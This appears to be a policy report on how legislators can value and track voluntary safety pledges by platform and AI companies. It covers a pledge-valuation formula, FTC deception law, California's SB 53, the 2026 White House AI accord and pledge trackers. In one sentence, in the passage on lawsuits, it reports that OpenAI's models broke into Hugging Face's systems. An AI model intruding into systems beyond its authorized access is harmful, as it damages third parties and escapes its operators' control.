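The Seoul promise to publish a framework had a deadline. Ten of the sixteen original signers published one, and most of those ten that hadn't already done so published in the final weeks. The White House commitments had no deadlines, and companies could show evidence for only about half of what they had promised. This suggests that deadlines work, but the promises also differed in difficulty. A small team can write a framework in a few weeks, whereas protecting a company's models from determined thieves takes years and a great deal of money.

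Incentives also affect which promises companies keep. All sixteen White House signers earned the point for reporting what their models can do, although they had no deadline. Describing a model's abilities also helps sell it. By contrast, at most two companies showed that they had a program to detect insider threats, which is expensive and attracts few customers.

The other promises made in Seoul are a fairer comparison, because the same companies made them on the same day. The signers kept their promise to publish a framework by a set date far more visibly than their undated promises to set clear thresholds and explain any changes. But companies also had more reason to worry about missing the date, because a late framework is easier to spot than a vague threshold, which takes an expert to recognize.

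Deadlines therefore seem to help most in getting companies to produce something outsiders can see. They do less to improve the quality of that work unless companies also promise what it will contain. The White House accord's December 2026 deadlines have the same weakness.

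## How much weight to give a new pledge

When a company announces a safety measure while a bill on the same subject is pending, a legislator has to judge both how much the measure is worth and how much it reduces the bill's chance of passing. People arguing about pledges often consider only one of these. A campaigner may count any pledge that weakens a bill as a loss, while a company will usually compare its pledge with no protection at all. A rough calculation can account for both effects.

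### Valuing a pledge

Let the benefit of the bill be 1, assuming it becomes law and works. The value of the pledge, V, is a fraction of that benefit:

V = k × a × s × d

- k is the chance that the company introduces the measure and that it works as described.
- a is additionality, the part of the measure that the company would not have done anyway.
- s is the strength of the measure compared with the bill, if the company does everything it promised.
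- d is the share of the period for which the measure stays in place.

Suppose a bill would make teenagers' accounts private, block messages from strangers and let families sue platforms. A company promises the private accounts and the message limits, and a legislator thinks these would provide 40% of the bill's benefit. She gives the company a 50% chance of delivering them, thinks it would have done 40% of the work anyway, and expects the measures to last for seven of the next ten years. Then

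V = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084.

The four figures together make the pledge worth about 8% as much as the bill, even though none of them is especially pessimistic.

If the bill passes, the pledge adds almost nothing, because the law will require the same measures. It matters mainly if the bill fails. If the pledge lowers the bill's chance of passing from p₀ to p₁, the expected benefit to the public changes from p₀ to

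p₁ + (1 − p₁) × V.

If a pledge cuts a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 20%, the expected benefit drops from 0.30 to 0.267, so the public would have been better off without the pledge. If it cuts the chance from 5% to 3%, the expected benefit rises from 0.05 to 0.11.

### Why the bill's prospects matter so much

In relative terms, the pledge hurt the weaker bill more, reducing its chance of passing by two-fifths, compared with a third for the stronger bill. But with a 5% chance of passing, the weaker bill had an expected benefit of only 0.05, compared with 0.084 for the pledge, so the public would gain from the pledge even if it killed that bill.

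The same is true whenever the bill's chance of passing is smaller than V. If the chance is larger than V, the answer depends on how far the pledge lowers it. A bill that starts at 30% can drop to about 23.6% before the pledge does more harm than good. If pledges always cut a bill's chance by a third, this one would do more good than harm only if the bill started below about 22%.

The calculation should use the chance that the law takes effect, which can be much lower than the chance that it passes, as NetChoice's injunction against California's children's code shows. If a court has a 40% chance of blocking the law in the example, the 30% chance without the pledge becomes 18%, and the 20% chance with it becomes 12%. With this legal risk included, the pledge raises the expected benefit from 0.18 to 0.194 instead of lowering it.

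The table varies the chance that the company delivers and leaves everything else as it was.

| Chance that the company delivers | Value of the pledge | Expected benefit if the bill's chance falls from 30% to 20% | Expected benefit if it falls from 5% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | 0.300 (stays at 30%) | 0.050 (stays at 5%) |
| 25% | 0.042 | 0.234 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.111 |
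| 75% | 0.126 | 0.301 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.168 | 0.334 | 0.193 |

With the stronger bill, the pledge breaks even when the company has about a 74% chance of delivering, while with the weaker bill it helps in every row. Making the measures last longer would not change the result for the stronger bill, because the expected benefit would be 0.296 even if they lasted all ten years.

Each part of a pledge should be valued separately, since companies tend to keep the easy promises and neglect the hard ones. If one measure has a 90% chance of delivery and would provide 10% of the bill's benefit, and another has a 20% chance and would provide 50%, valuing them separately gives 0.19, before any discount for additionality or duration. Multiplying their average chance by their combined strength gives 0.33, which overstates the pledge's value.

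### Which figures have evidence behind them

The chance of delivery has the most evidence. In the two tests of platforms' safety features, 36% and 41% worked adequately. The sixteen White House signatories could document about half of what they had promised on AI. The 50% in the example is therefore a little high for a platform feature, though the studies used different standards and none measured exactly what k stands for.

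Collections of broken promises are less useful for judging a new pledge. Accountable Tech, for instance, reports that Google promised in 2022 to delete records of users' visits to abortion clinics but was still storing some of them when the group later checked. This is a good reason to check Google's next promise about location data. But the group picked its cases because the companies had failed, so the cases can't show how often companies fail.

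There is some evidence on how long pledges last, mostly from the privacy programs that faded once Congress lost interest. Whether a company would have done the same thing without the pledge is usually a guess, because outsiders rarely see what it had planned. Readers can judge a pledge's strength by comparing its text with the bill's, but even careful readers could still disagree about how much of the bill's benefit comes from, say, the right to sue.

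The pledge's effect on the bill's chance of passing is one of the most important figures and the least certain. Malhotra and colleagues measured officials' attitudes, but survey answers can't be converted into a percentage-point change in that chance.

These uncertainties multiply. A pessimist who used 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 for the four inputs would value the pledge at 0.018, while an optimist who used 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 would value it at 0.30, about 17 times as much. The result is too uncertain to quote as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for finding out which disagreements affect the decision. For example, two legislators who disagree about additionality may find that they would reach the same decision anyway, and that they should be arguing about whether the bill can pass.

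### What the date should change

Without studies comparing pledges made close to a vote with other pledges, timing alone is no reason to discount their figures or assume they are less likely to be kept.

A better question is whether the company has a finished product. Instagram had one when it announced Teen Accounts, but Facebook did not when it announced Clear History. A pledge made right before a hearing, with no product ready, deserves a lower estimate of the chance of delivery. A pledge with a finished product deserves a higher estimate, but often a lower figure for additionality, since the company must have started work before anyone scheduled the hearing. These adjustments can cancel out. A 90% chance of delivery with 30% additionality gives the same value as a 30% chance of delivery with 90% additionality.

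The date may also affect how long we should expect the measure to last, if it suggests that the company acted because of the bill. Lowering d from 0.7 to 0.6 in the example reduces the expected benefit only from 0.267 to 0.258, a small change compared with the pledge's effect on the bill. If the pledge lowered the bill's chance to 25% rather than 20%, the expected benefit would be 0.313, and the pledge would be worth having.

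Legislators partly control how much a pledge lowers a bill's chance of passing. If none of them changed position because of the pledge, the bill would keep its 30% chance and the expected benefit would rise to 0.359. A committee chair who can delay a markup has good reason to consider this, since the chair's reaction may move the bill's chance by several percentage points. A member with one vote out of 435 has less influence, but can still welcome a company's measure and vote for the bill.

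Companies have no reason to make a pledge to stop a bill if they expect legislators to pass it regardless. Legislators who want such pledges therefore have to offer something in return, preferably before companies decide what to promise. Senator Lieberman's 1994 bill on video game ratings included such an offer.

### Whether a pledge outlives the threat

Critics of self-regulation argue that a company keeps a pledge made under threat of legislation only as long as the threat lasts, because dropping the measure saves money and the company has little to fear once the bill has failed. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued along these lines from history after the White House accord. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she recalled that social media companies had also offered to police themselves a decade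 earlier, and said repeating this with AI would be an enormous mistake.

The usual reply is that without the threat of a law, companies would make no costly pledges. A company facing no pressure will promise what it already does or what helps its sales. In the economic models, companies pledge more when a law is more likely, so a legislator should expect the most valuable offers when a bill looks likely to pass. Those offers can also do the most damage, because they may stop a bill that would probably have passed.

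Both arguments can be right, since one concerns how long a pledge lasts and the other how much it contains. In the example, if a company has an 8% chance of dropping its measures at the end of each year, they will be in place for an average of about seven years out of ten. If the threat disappears after two years and the annual chance then rises to 30%, the average falls to about 4.6 years, and the value of the pledge falls from 0.084 to 0.055.

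The video game ratings continued after the threat of legislation had passed because stores and console makers had their own reasons to insist on them. A legislator can therefore ask what would make the company keep its promise if the bill failed. This could be a contract with customers, an insurer's requirement, a foreign law or the cost of removing the measure. If nothing would, the figure for duration should be low.

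Threats can also come from outside Congress. The FTC's plan to investigate AI companies became public the day after the accord was signed (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), so signing would not have ended all of a company's problems in Washington.

### A checklist for new pledges

Six questions help to set the four figures.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign | Figure it affects |
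|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pledge name a measure? | Accounts for under-16s will be private | The company will do more for teenagers | Chance of delivery, strength |
| Does it have a deadline? | A date for the finished measure | No date, or a date only for the first step | Chance of delivery |
| Can outsiders check it? | Researchers can test it, or an auditor publishes results | Only the company reports on it | Chance of delivery, duration |
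| Is there a penalty for breaking it? | A regulator, customer or business partner can punish the company | The company risks only bad press | Chance of delivery, duration |
| Is it a default or a user tool? | It applies automatically | Users have to find it and switch it on | Strength |
| Had the company already planned it? | The company changed its plans or budget | It was already in testing, or another country requires it | Additionality |

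There is no evidence for scoring each answer with a fixed number of points. For platform features, whether a protection is on by default or has to be switched on probably deserves the most weight. If one in ten teenagers switches on a tool and nine in ten keep a default, the default protects nine times as many, and no plausible difference in the deadline would make up for that.

Good signs in a pledge can also work against each other. A penalty, or any other way of making the pledge enforceable, may make a company more likely to deliver but lead it to promise less.

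### Deception law

The FTC can already act against some broken promises. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that says its app blocks messages from strangers when the app does not may be breaking the law, even if no law requires the app to block them.

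In October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. Investigators in a deception case need to know both what a company told the public and what it did. The agency also planned to make executives testify.

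Consumer protection law applies more easily to a claim about what a product does now than to a promise about the future. A company that misses a deadline can say it meant to keep its promise but ran into difficulties. A company that announces it is dropping a measure has not misled anyone about what it will do from then on. The claim or promise must also affect consumers. A parent may choose an app because of its safety settings, but few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised the White House to guard its model weights.

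The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement either. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek a penalty if the company violates that order. It did this with Facebook, which accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. State laws are often stricter. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same day as the FTC's demands, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

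Doubts about relying on the FTC go back to at least 2011, when the Commerce Department was considering industry privacy codes that the FTC would enforce. In *Can Privacy Self-Regulation Work for Consumers?*, Hoofnagle (2011) called the assumption that the FTC could police such promises "problematic". He also described how companies build businesses just outside the reach of a rule. Data brokers, for example, sold information much like a credit report to the same kinds of customers while staying largely outside the law on credit reports. A company can likewise word a pledge narrowly enough to do what it wants without breaking it.

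The agency's independence is also a problem. Khan advised taking reports of the AI investigation "with a huge grain of salt", because the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, had said that the president decides what the agency does. The agency sent its demands ten days later, which is more than one would expect from her remark, but an investigation can still end without a case. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force and attended the meeting at which the six companies agreed to their deadlines, according to Stan. He knows what they promised, but if he accused them of ignoring the accord, he would also have to call the administration's own agreement a failure.

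### The PROMISE Act and California's SB 53

Some legislators have tried to make companies' promises binding by statute. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, introduced the PROMISE Act in 2021. It would have required platforms to publish their content moderation policies and allowed the FTC to act against platforms that did not follow their own. Congress did not pass it.

Senator Lee's office's *S. 427 The PROMISE Act* argues for the bill by comparing technology executives' statements with their companies' decisions. It quotes Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, saying that impartiality was the company's "guiding principle", and then lists times when Twitter restricted conservative accounts and stories. The comparison also shows how hard such a law would be to apply. A list of restrictions on one side cannot prove bias without a count of restrictions on the other. Mark Zuckerberg's statement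 that Facebook believes in giving people a voice is too vague for anyone to violate. And the government would have had to decide whether a private company's editorial choices were fair, which raises free-speech problems.

The idea would work better for safety features, because whether teenagers' accounts are private by default is a factual question that doesn't require a political judgment. But companies could still avoid liability by promising less, just as they could under Lee's bill by writing vaguer policies.

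California's SB 53 goes further because it requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they cannot avoid the law by staying silent. The framework must cover certain subjects, including how the developer uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a significant change has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The law also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework. This ban is easier to apply than general deception law, because nobody has to show that a consumer was misled.

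SB 53's penalties are modest. The law applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. Each company also writes its own framework, so a statement that it "may consider" a pause is as unenforceable under SB 53 as it was before.

How much the law adds will depend on whether California challenges such wording. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress could still override all three laws with a weaker federal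 standard, which is a reason to give state enforceability less weight when judging a pledge.

Some lawsuits do not depend on a company having made a promise. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm sued OpenAI under a California computer fraud law (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). For harms like this, existing law may restrain a company more than any pledge, so a pledge adds less.

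### Scoring the White House accord

Opinions of the September 2026 accord vary widely. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves important questions open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. The accord's result on the checklist is mixed.

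| Question | The accord, including the December deadlines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Named measure | An internal team, an auditor and a board committee, but no required content for the minimum standards | Partly |
| Deadline | Dates for setting up the team and hiring the auditor, none for completing an audit | Partly |
| Outside check | An auditor that the company chooses and pays, with no duty to publish the results | Partly |
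| Penalty | None | No |
| Default or user tool | The controls apply without users doing anything | Yes |
| New measure | All six companies already had safety frameworks, but outside audits and board reviews may be new for some | Partly |

Deception law is a poor substitute for the missing penalty. Stan reported that the White House itself published the December commitments, on one of its X accounts. A government statement about what companies have agreed to is a weaker basis for a case than a company's own claim to its customers. The FTC would have a much easier case if a company later advertised its models as independently audited when nobody had audited them.

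Duball notes that when reporters asked President Trump about enforcement, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. But he was talking about people who misuse AI models, so we can infer little from the omission about what would happen to a company that broke the accord.

The promise about the board committee may be the most valuable part of the pledge, but unfortunately it has the softest wording. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. The company already had people who saw the danger, so another internal team would not have solved that problem, but a committee of independent directors that heard from them directly might have.

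Some illustrative figures show how the accord compares with Senator Warner's bill. The companies will probably do most of what they promised, because hiring an auditor is easy, so the chance of delivery might be 80%. Additionality might be 40%, given what the companies already did. Since it omits the bill's strictest provisions, the accord might provide 20% of the bill's benefit. It might last for half of the next ten years, since a new president could abandon it in January 2029. Its value is then

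V = 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.032.

Warner's bill had poor prospects when the companies signed the accord. If the bill had a 3% chance of becoming law, the accord was worth slightly more than the bill's expected benefit. A legislator could reasonably have welcomed the accord.

The same accord could do harm in 2027. Suppose a similar bill has a 20% chance of becoming law in the new Congress, after accounting for a possible veto, and companies use the accord to lower that chance to 15%. The expected benefit would fall from 0.20 to 0.177. The public would be worse off if the accord reduced the bill's chance by more than about 2.6 percentage points.

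Legislators could ask the companies to publish their audit results and to write the audits into the frameworks that SB 53 covers. California could then fine a company that skipped an audit, at least until the company changed its framework and explained why. If these changes raised the accord's strength to 35% and its duration to 70%, its value would rise from 0.032 to 0.078. Companies might find the stricter promise harder to keep, but even with a 60% chance of delivery, its value would be 0.059, nearly twice the current accord's.

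## How to track pledges, and who does it now

A complete list of a company's past pledges, with the outcome of each, would be the best guide to whether it will keep its next one. None of the main public trackers provides that. Issue One's *Big Tech's Broken Promises* and Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* cover social media platforms. Issue One is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, and Pitt Cyber is part of the University of Pittsburgh. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the grades that outside experts give AI companies.

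Companies also report on themselves. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, collects AI companies' reports on how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. Platforms report on their work against false information under an EU code, which the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes.

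| Run by | What it records | Latest known activity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue One | Promises it considers broken | October 2025 | Kept promises |
| Pitt Cyber | Changes to platforms' election policies, by month | January 2026 | Whether platforms carried out the policies |
| Future of Life Institute | Grades for nine AI companies in six areas | July 2026 | Most individual promises and their deadlines |
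| OECD | Reports that companies write themselves | November 2026 | Independent checks |
| European Commission and signatories | Signatories' reports on commitments they chose | New reports in March 2026, new signatory in October | Commitments that signatories declined |

The two self-reporting schemes were active in late 2026. The OECD published its newest report on November 19, and in October Torrente (2026) announced in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* that the French climate-information group QuotaClimat had joined the EU code. The AI Safety Index comes out twice a year, but on December 2, 2026, exactly a year after the previous winter's edition, the institute's website still featured the summer one.

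The platform trackers seem to have stalled. Pittsburgh's is labeled "Updated Monthly", but its newest entry was four months old at the end of May 2026. When the Future of Life Institute checked two trackers of AI companies by Zach Stein-Perlman (AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims) in summer 2026, neither had changed since September 2025.

### Lists of broken promises

Issue One launched its tracker in 2024 with more than 100 broken promises by Meta, X, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. The tracker sorts them into eight categories, including elections, privacy and children's safety. It also sorts them by whether the company made the promise in testimony, a product launch, another public announcement or its terms and conditions.

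Each entry has one date for the promise and another for the evidence against it. The evidence can predate the promise, because Issue One includes statements that contradicted evidence available when the company made them. The time between the dates therefore doesn't always show how long a promise lasted.

Some dates are also wrong. The tracker lists TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers under March 23, 2023, the day the company's chief executive testified to Congress, but TikTok had announced the limit on March 1. A test with seven-day windows would therefore count the announcement as made on the day of the hearing, when it actually fell outside the window.

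The evidence does not always match the promise either. One entry concerns Twitter's promise to act against links to hateful content, but the evidence is a network of Instagram accounts. Many other entries are standing rules, such as Facebook's ban on offers to smuggle people across borders. Researchers found groups making such offers, which shows poor enforcement, but a rule is not a promise that nobody will break it, and on a platform with billions of posts, someone can find a violation of almost any rule.

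The tracker's biggest flaw is that it leaves out kept promises, so nobody can use it to calculate how often companies break their promises. Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Launches Facebook “Broken Promises” Website* (2022) describes an earlier database, which lists 415 content violations on Facebook in 16 categories. That database also leaves out kept promises.

Suppose a tracker lists 30 promises that a company broke. The company's failure rate is 75% if it made 40 promises over the same period, but 10% if it made 300. The table applies both rates to the earlier example, in which a pledge cuts a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 20%.

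| | 30 broken out of 40 | 30 broken out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 75% | 10% |
| Chance that the company delivers the next pledge | 25% | 90% |
| Value of that pledge | 0.042 | 0.151 |
| Expected benefit with the pledge | 0.234 | 0.321 |
| Expected benefit without it | 0.300 | 0.300 |

A list of 30 failures does not show whether a pledge leaves the public better or worse off.

A list of broken promises can't settle the question of timing either. Suppose the company made 15 of its 30 broken promises in the week before a hearing. If it made 150 of its 300 promises in such weeks, it broke 10% of them, the same share as at other times. If it made only 60 of the 300 in such weeks, it broke 25% of those and about 6% of the rest.

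Promises with unclear outcomes belong in the record too. If a company kept 180 of its 300 promises and broke 30, and nobody can tell what happened to the other 90, its failure rate is between 10% and 40%.

### Policy timelines and scorecards

Pitt Cyber's timeline includes policies whether or not they worked out, which makes it a fairer starting point. It also includes reversals, but as separate entries that a reader has to connect. For example, YouTube said in December 2020 that it would remove false claims of election fraud, and in June 2023 it stopped removing such claims about past elections. Most entries give only a month, so they can't be used in a test with seven-day windows.

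The AI Safety Index is better for following a company's general safety practices. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes changes easier to see. But few of the indicators concern particular promises. For example, one gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep all its promises and still score badly on both.

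The institute's seven reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

Mistral, which came last in the July edition, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release open models, which customers can adapt with their own safety controls. A record of pledges would avoid part of this dispute, because it would compare each company's actions with its own promises. But it could make a company that promises almost nothing look reliable, so readers would need to see what each company promised as well as whether it kept the promise.

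### Companies reporting on themselves

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organizations that had pledged to submit a report under a new version of its framework. By November 19, at least 20 of them, just over a third, had a new report on the OECD's website. Amazon and Mistral had pledged but had no new report there. Anthropic published one but was not on the list of pledgers.

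The others had not necessarily broken their promise. The OECD encouraged companies to submit reports by September 1 so it could include them in its next review, but it accepts them at any time. Even so, publishing the names in advance lets anyone count how many companies followed through.

The OECD does not review or verify the reports before publication, so their contents are harder to judge. The reports' dates are also weak evidence of the companies' own timing. Of the 35 reports published that autumn, 31 are dated October 2, so the OECD probably released them together.

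The EU's disinformation code has stronger checks. It contains 43 commitments, and an independent auditor must assess every year whether the largest platforms comply with the ones they accepted, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But signatories can leave the code, and they choose which commitments to accept. A platform that keeps all ten commitments it accepted therefore has a higher compliance rate than one that keeps 32 of 40, even though the second platform keeps more commitments.

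Companies can also accept fewer commitments over time, as Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* warned. A tracker that compares companies only with their current commitments would miss this.

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that studies disinformation, doubts that a voluntary code can fix problems rooted in platforms' business models, and warns that work on the code would use up resources needed to enforce the law. Tracking pledges uses up those resources too, so a small organization would do better to cover a few companies and one subject completely than to collect scattered failures from the whole industry.

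### What a better record would contain

Whoever keeps the record should enter each pledge when the company makes it, along with what would count as fulfilling it. Waiting for the outcome makes it tempting to record only failures, or to choose a test the company has already passed or failed.

The last column below shows the record filled in for OpenAI's pledge to submit a report to the OECD. HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that produced the code.

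| Field | What to enter | OpenAI's 2026 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The promise itself, without paraphrase | OpenAI is on a list of organizations that "pledged to complete a HAIP report using the new framework" |
| Archived copy | A saved copy of the source, with the date of saving | To save: the OECD's page of May 29, 2026 |
| Date, and who chose it | The day of the announcement, not of the press coverage | May 28, 2026, at an OECD launch event |
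| Nearest events | Hearings, votes and summits on both sides, including canceled ones | G7 digital ministers' meeting, same day |
| Promised deadline | The company's own date, or "none" | None, though the OECD encouraged reports by September 1 |
| Earlier practice | What the company already did | It published a report under the first version in April 2025 |
| Test of completion | A result that an outsider could check | A new OpenAI report appears on the OECD's website |
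| Evidence | Documents or test results, with dates | The OECD lists a report published on October 2, 2026 |
| Status at 6 months | Kept, partly kept, broken, not due or unclear | Kept |
| Status at 12 and 24 months | The same, checked again | Due in May 2027 and May 2028 |
| Later changes to the wording | Old and new text, with dates | Compare with the archived copy at each check |

"Kept" here means only that OpenAI submitted a report. If the test were the report's accuracy, the status would be "unclear". The pledge also probably changed little about what OpenAI did, since it had submitted a report the year before.

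Each check of a safety feature should record separately whether the feature exists, works and is still on by default. A company's own description can establish whether the feature exists, but rarely whether it works. The EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech has a better test, in which outside organizations report posts to the platforms and the European Commission publishes how much of that material the companies reviewed within 24 hours.

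Some measures end more than two years after they begin. YouTube kept its policy on election fraud claims for almost 30 months, and Instagram's Take a Break reminders lasted more than three years. Tracking should therefore continue past two years, with yearly checks of any measure that companies or legislators still cite.

Some pledges, such as a promise to "do more" for teenagers, can't be tested. They should stay in the record, marked as untestable. If a fifth of a company's pledges were untestable, a legislator would have good reason to ask for clearer wording next time.

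### Wood's proposals

Wood found that some platform announcements had no date and others did not say which countries they covered. He suggests that the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, look into creating a public database of child-safety changes. Each company would also publish a machine-readable list of its own changes by date and state where each one applies.

With such a change log, a program could download each company's list every day and spot new or altered entries. Researchers could then run the timing test without searching newsrooms for months. Wood proposes starting with guidance from regulators and making the logs a legal requirement if companies don't cooperate. His models are two EU databases, one of platforms' content moderation decisions and the other of their terms and conditions.

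The logs would not be enough on their own, because Wood wants them to record changes that companies have made, not changes they have promised. Facebook's Clear History would have been missing for at least nine months after Mark Zuckerberg announced it. Companies might also leave out removals. Instagram, for example, dropped the option to hide view counts and did not announce it. The logs need to include removals, and someone else still has to record the promises.

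Few companies have helped voluntarily. Eight of 50 (16%) replied to Wood's request for information for his first report, and five of 70 (7%) replied for his second. Posos Devrani argues that current rules reward companies for the changes they report rather than for verified results. She wants researchers to have a legal right to platforms' data, building on the existing right under the EU's Digital Services Act.

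### Who could keep the record

The Congressional Research Service already follows bills and hearings, so it could track pledges alongside them. It works for both parties, which would make its judgments harder to dismiss than a campaign group's. It would need a request from Congress, staff and permission to publish. It cannot force companies to answer, so a committee would have to ask the difficult questions.

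A regulator can demand information from companies and compare what they say with what it finds. In March 2026 Ofcom told platforms to enforce their minimum ages, protect children from grooming, make their feeds safer and stop testing products on children. In May Ofcom published a report on how they had responded, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concluded that social media companies had failed to enforce their minimum ages properly.

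To track pledges too, a regulator would need a mandate to monitor promises that go beyond the law, and enough independence to report failures that embarrass the government. That independence could be difficult for the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair sits on the task force behind the White House accord.

An outside auditor is the most realistic choice for tracking promises about a company's internal work, such as protecting AI models from theft. The auditor would need access to the company's systems and staff, the right to publish its conclusions, and a contract the company could not cancel over unfavorable conclusions. But an auditor usually examines one company at a time, so someone else would have to combine the results.

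A nonprofit could start soonest, since it needs nobody's permission to save announcements and test features. It would need funding for several years, because the later checks come after the first year. A group that also campaigns for laws should publish its rules for including pledges and have an outsider score a sample.

Public scoring may eventually persuade companies to cooperate. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index answered the institute's latest survey, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first. But xAI, which had answered before, did not respond to this one. A request from a committee would probably work better, judging by how many companies replied to Senator Warner about their election promises.

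### How a committee can use the record

After a congressional hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, and the committee usually publishes the answers. A useful question quotes the exact pledge and asks for something that can go into the record. For the White House accord, a member could ask each company which auditor it has hired, what the auditor may examine and when the public will see the results. Such specific questions make it easier to spot an evasive answer like "We take safety seriously." Knowingly giving a false answer to a committee investigation can also be a crime, so a company has more reason to be careful than in a blog post.

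Before the witnesses leave, the committee can set a date for them to return, preferably soon after the pledge's deadline. The accord's last deadlines fall on January 31, 2027, so a hearing in late February would give companies enough time to gather evidence. The committee should ask for documents two weeks beforehand so that its staff can check them.

A return date also gives companies a new occasion for announcements, and they may launch something the day before to have good news for the hearing. Such launches help them less if they are asked how existing measures performed over the previous six months, and if someone checks again a few months later, on a date the company doesn't know.

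A committee can also write the pledge into a bill as a condition, much as Senator Lieberman's 1994 bill did with video game ratings. A modern version could list each company's commitments. If an agency found that a company had dropped its commitments or failed to carry them out, a binding duty would apply to that company starting 90 days after the finding.

The bill would have to copy the commitments into its own text. If it referred only to a company's current policy, the company could avoid the duty by weakening the policy first. The bill would also need to specify who decides that a pledge has lapsed and what evidence is enough. Applying the duty only to the company that failed to keep its pledge would be fairer than punishing the whole industry, although a collective penalty would give companies a reason to pressure each other.

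Such a clause is most useful for keeping up the threat after attention moves elsewhere. In the earlier example, the pledge lost about a third of its value if the threat disappeared after two years, and a credible clause could prevent most of that loss. But a penalty can also lead companies to promise less, so the committee should settle the wording of the commitments before it offers to delay the binding duty.
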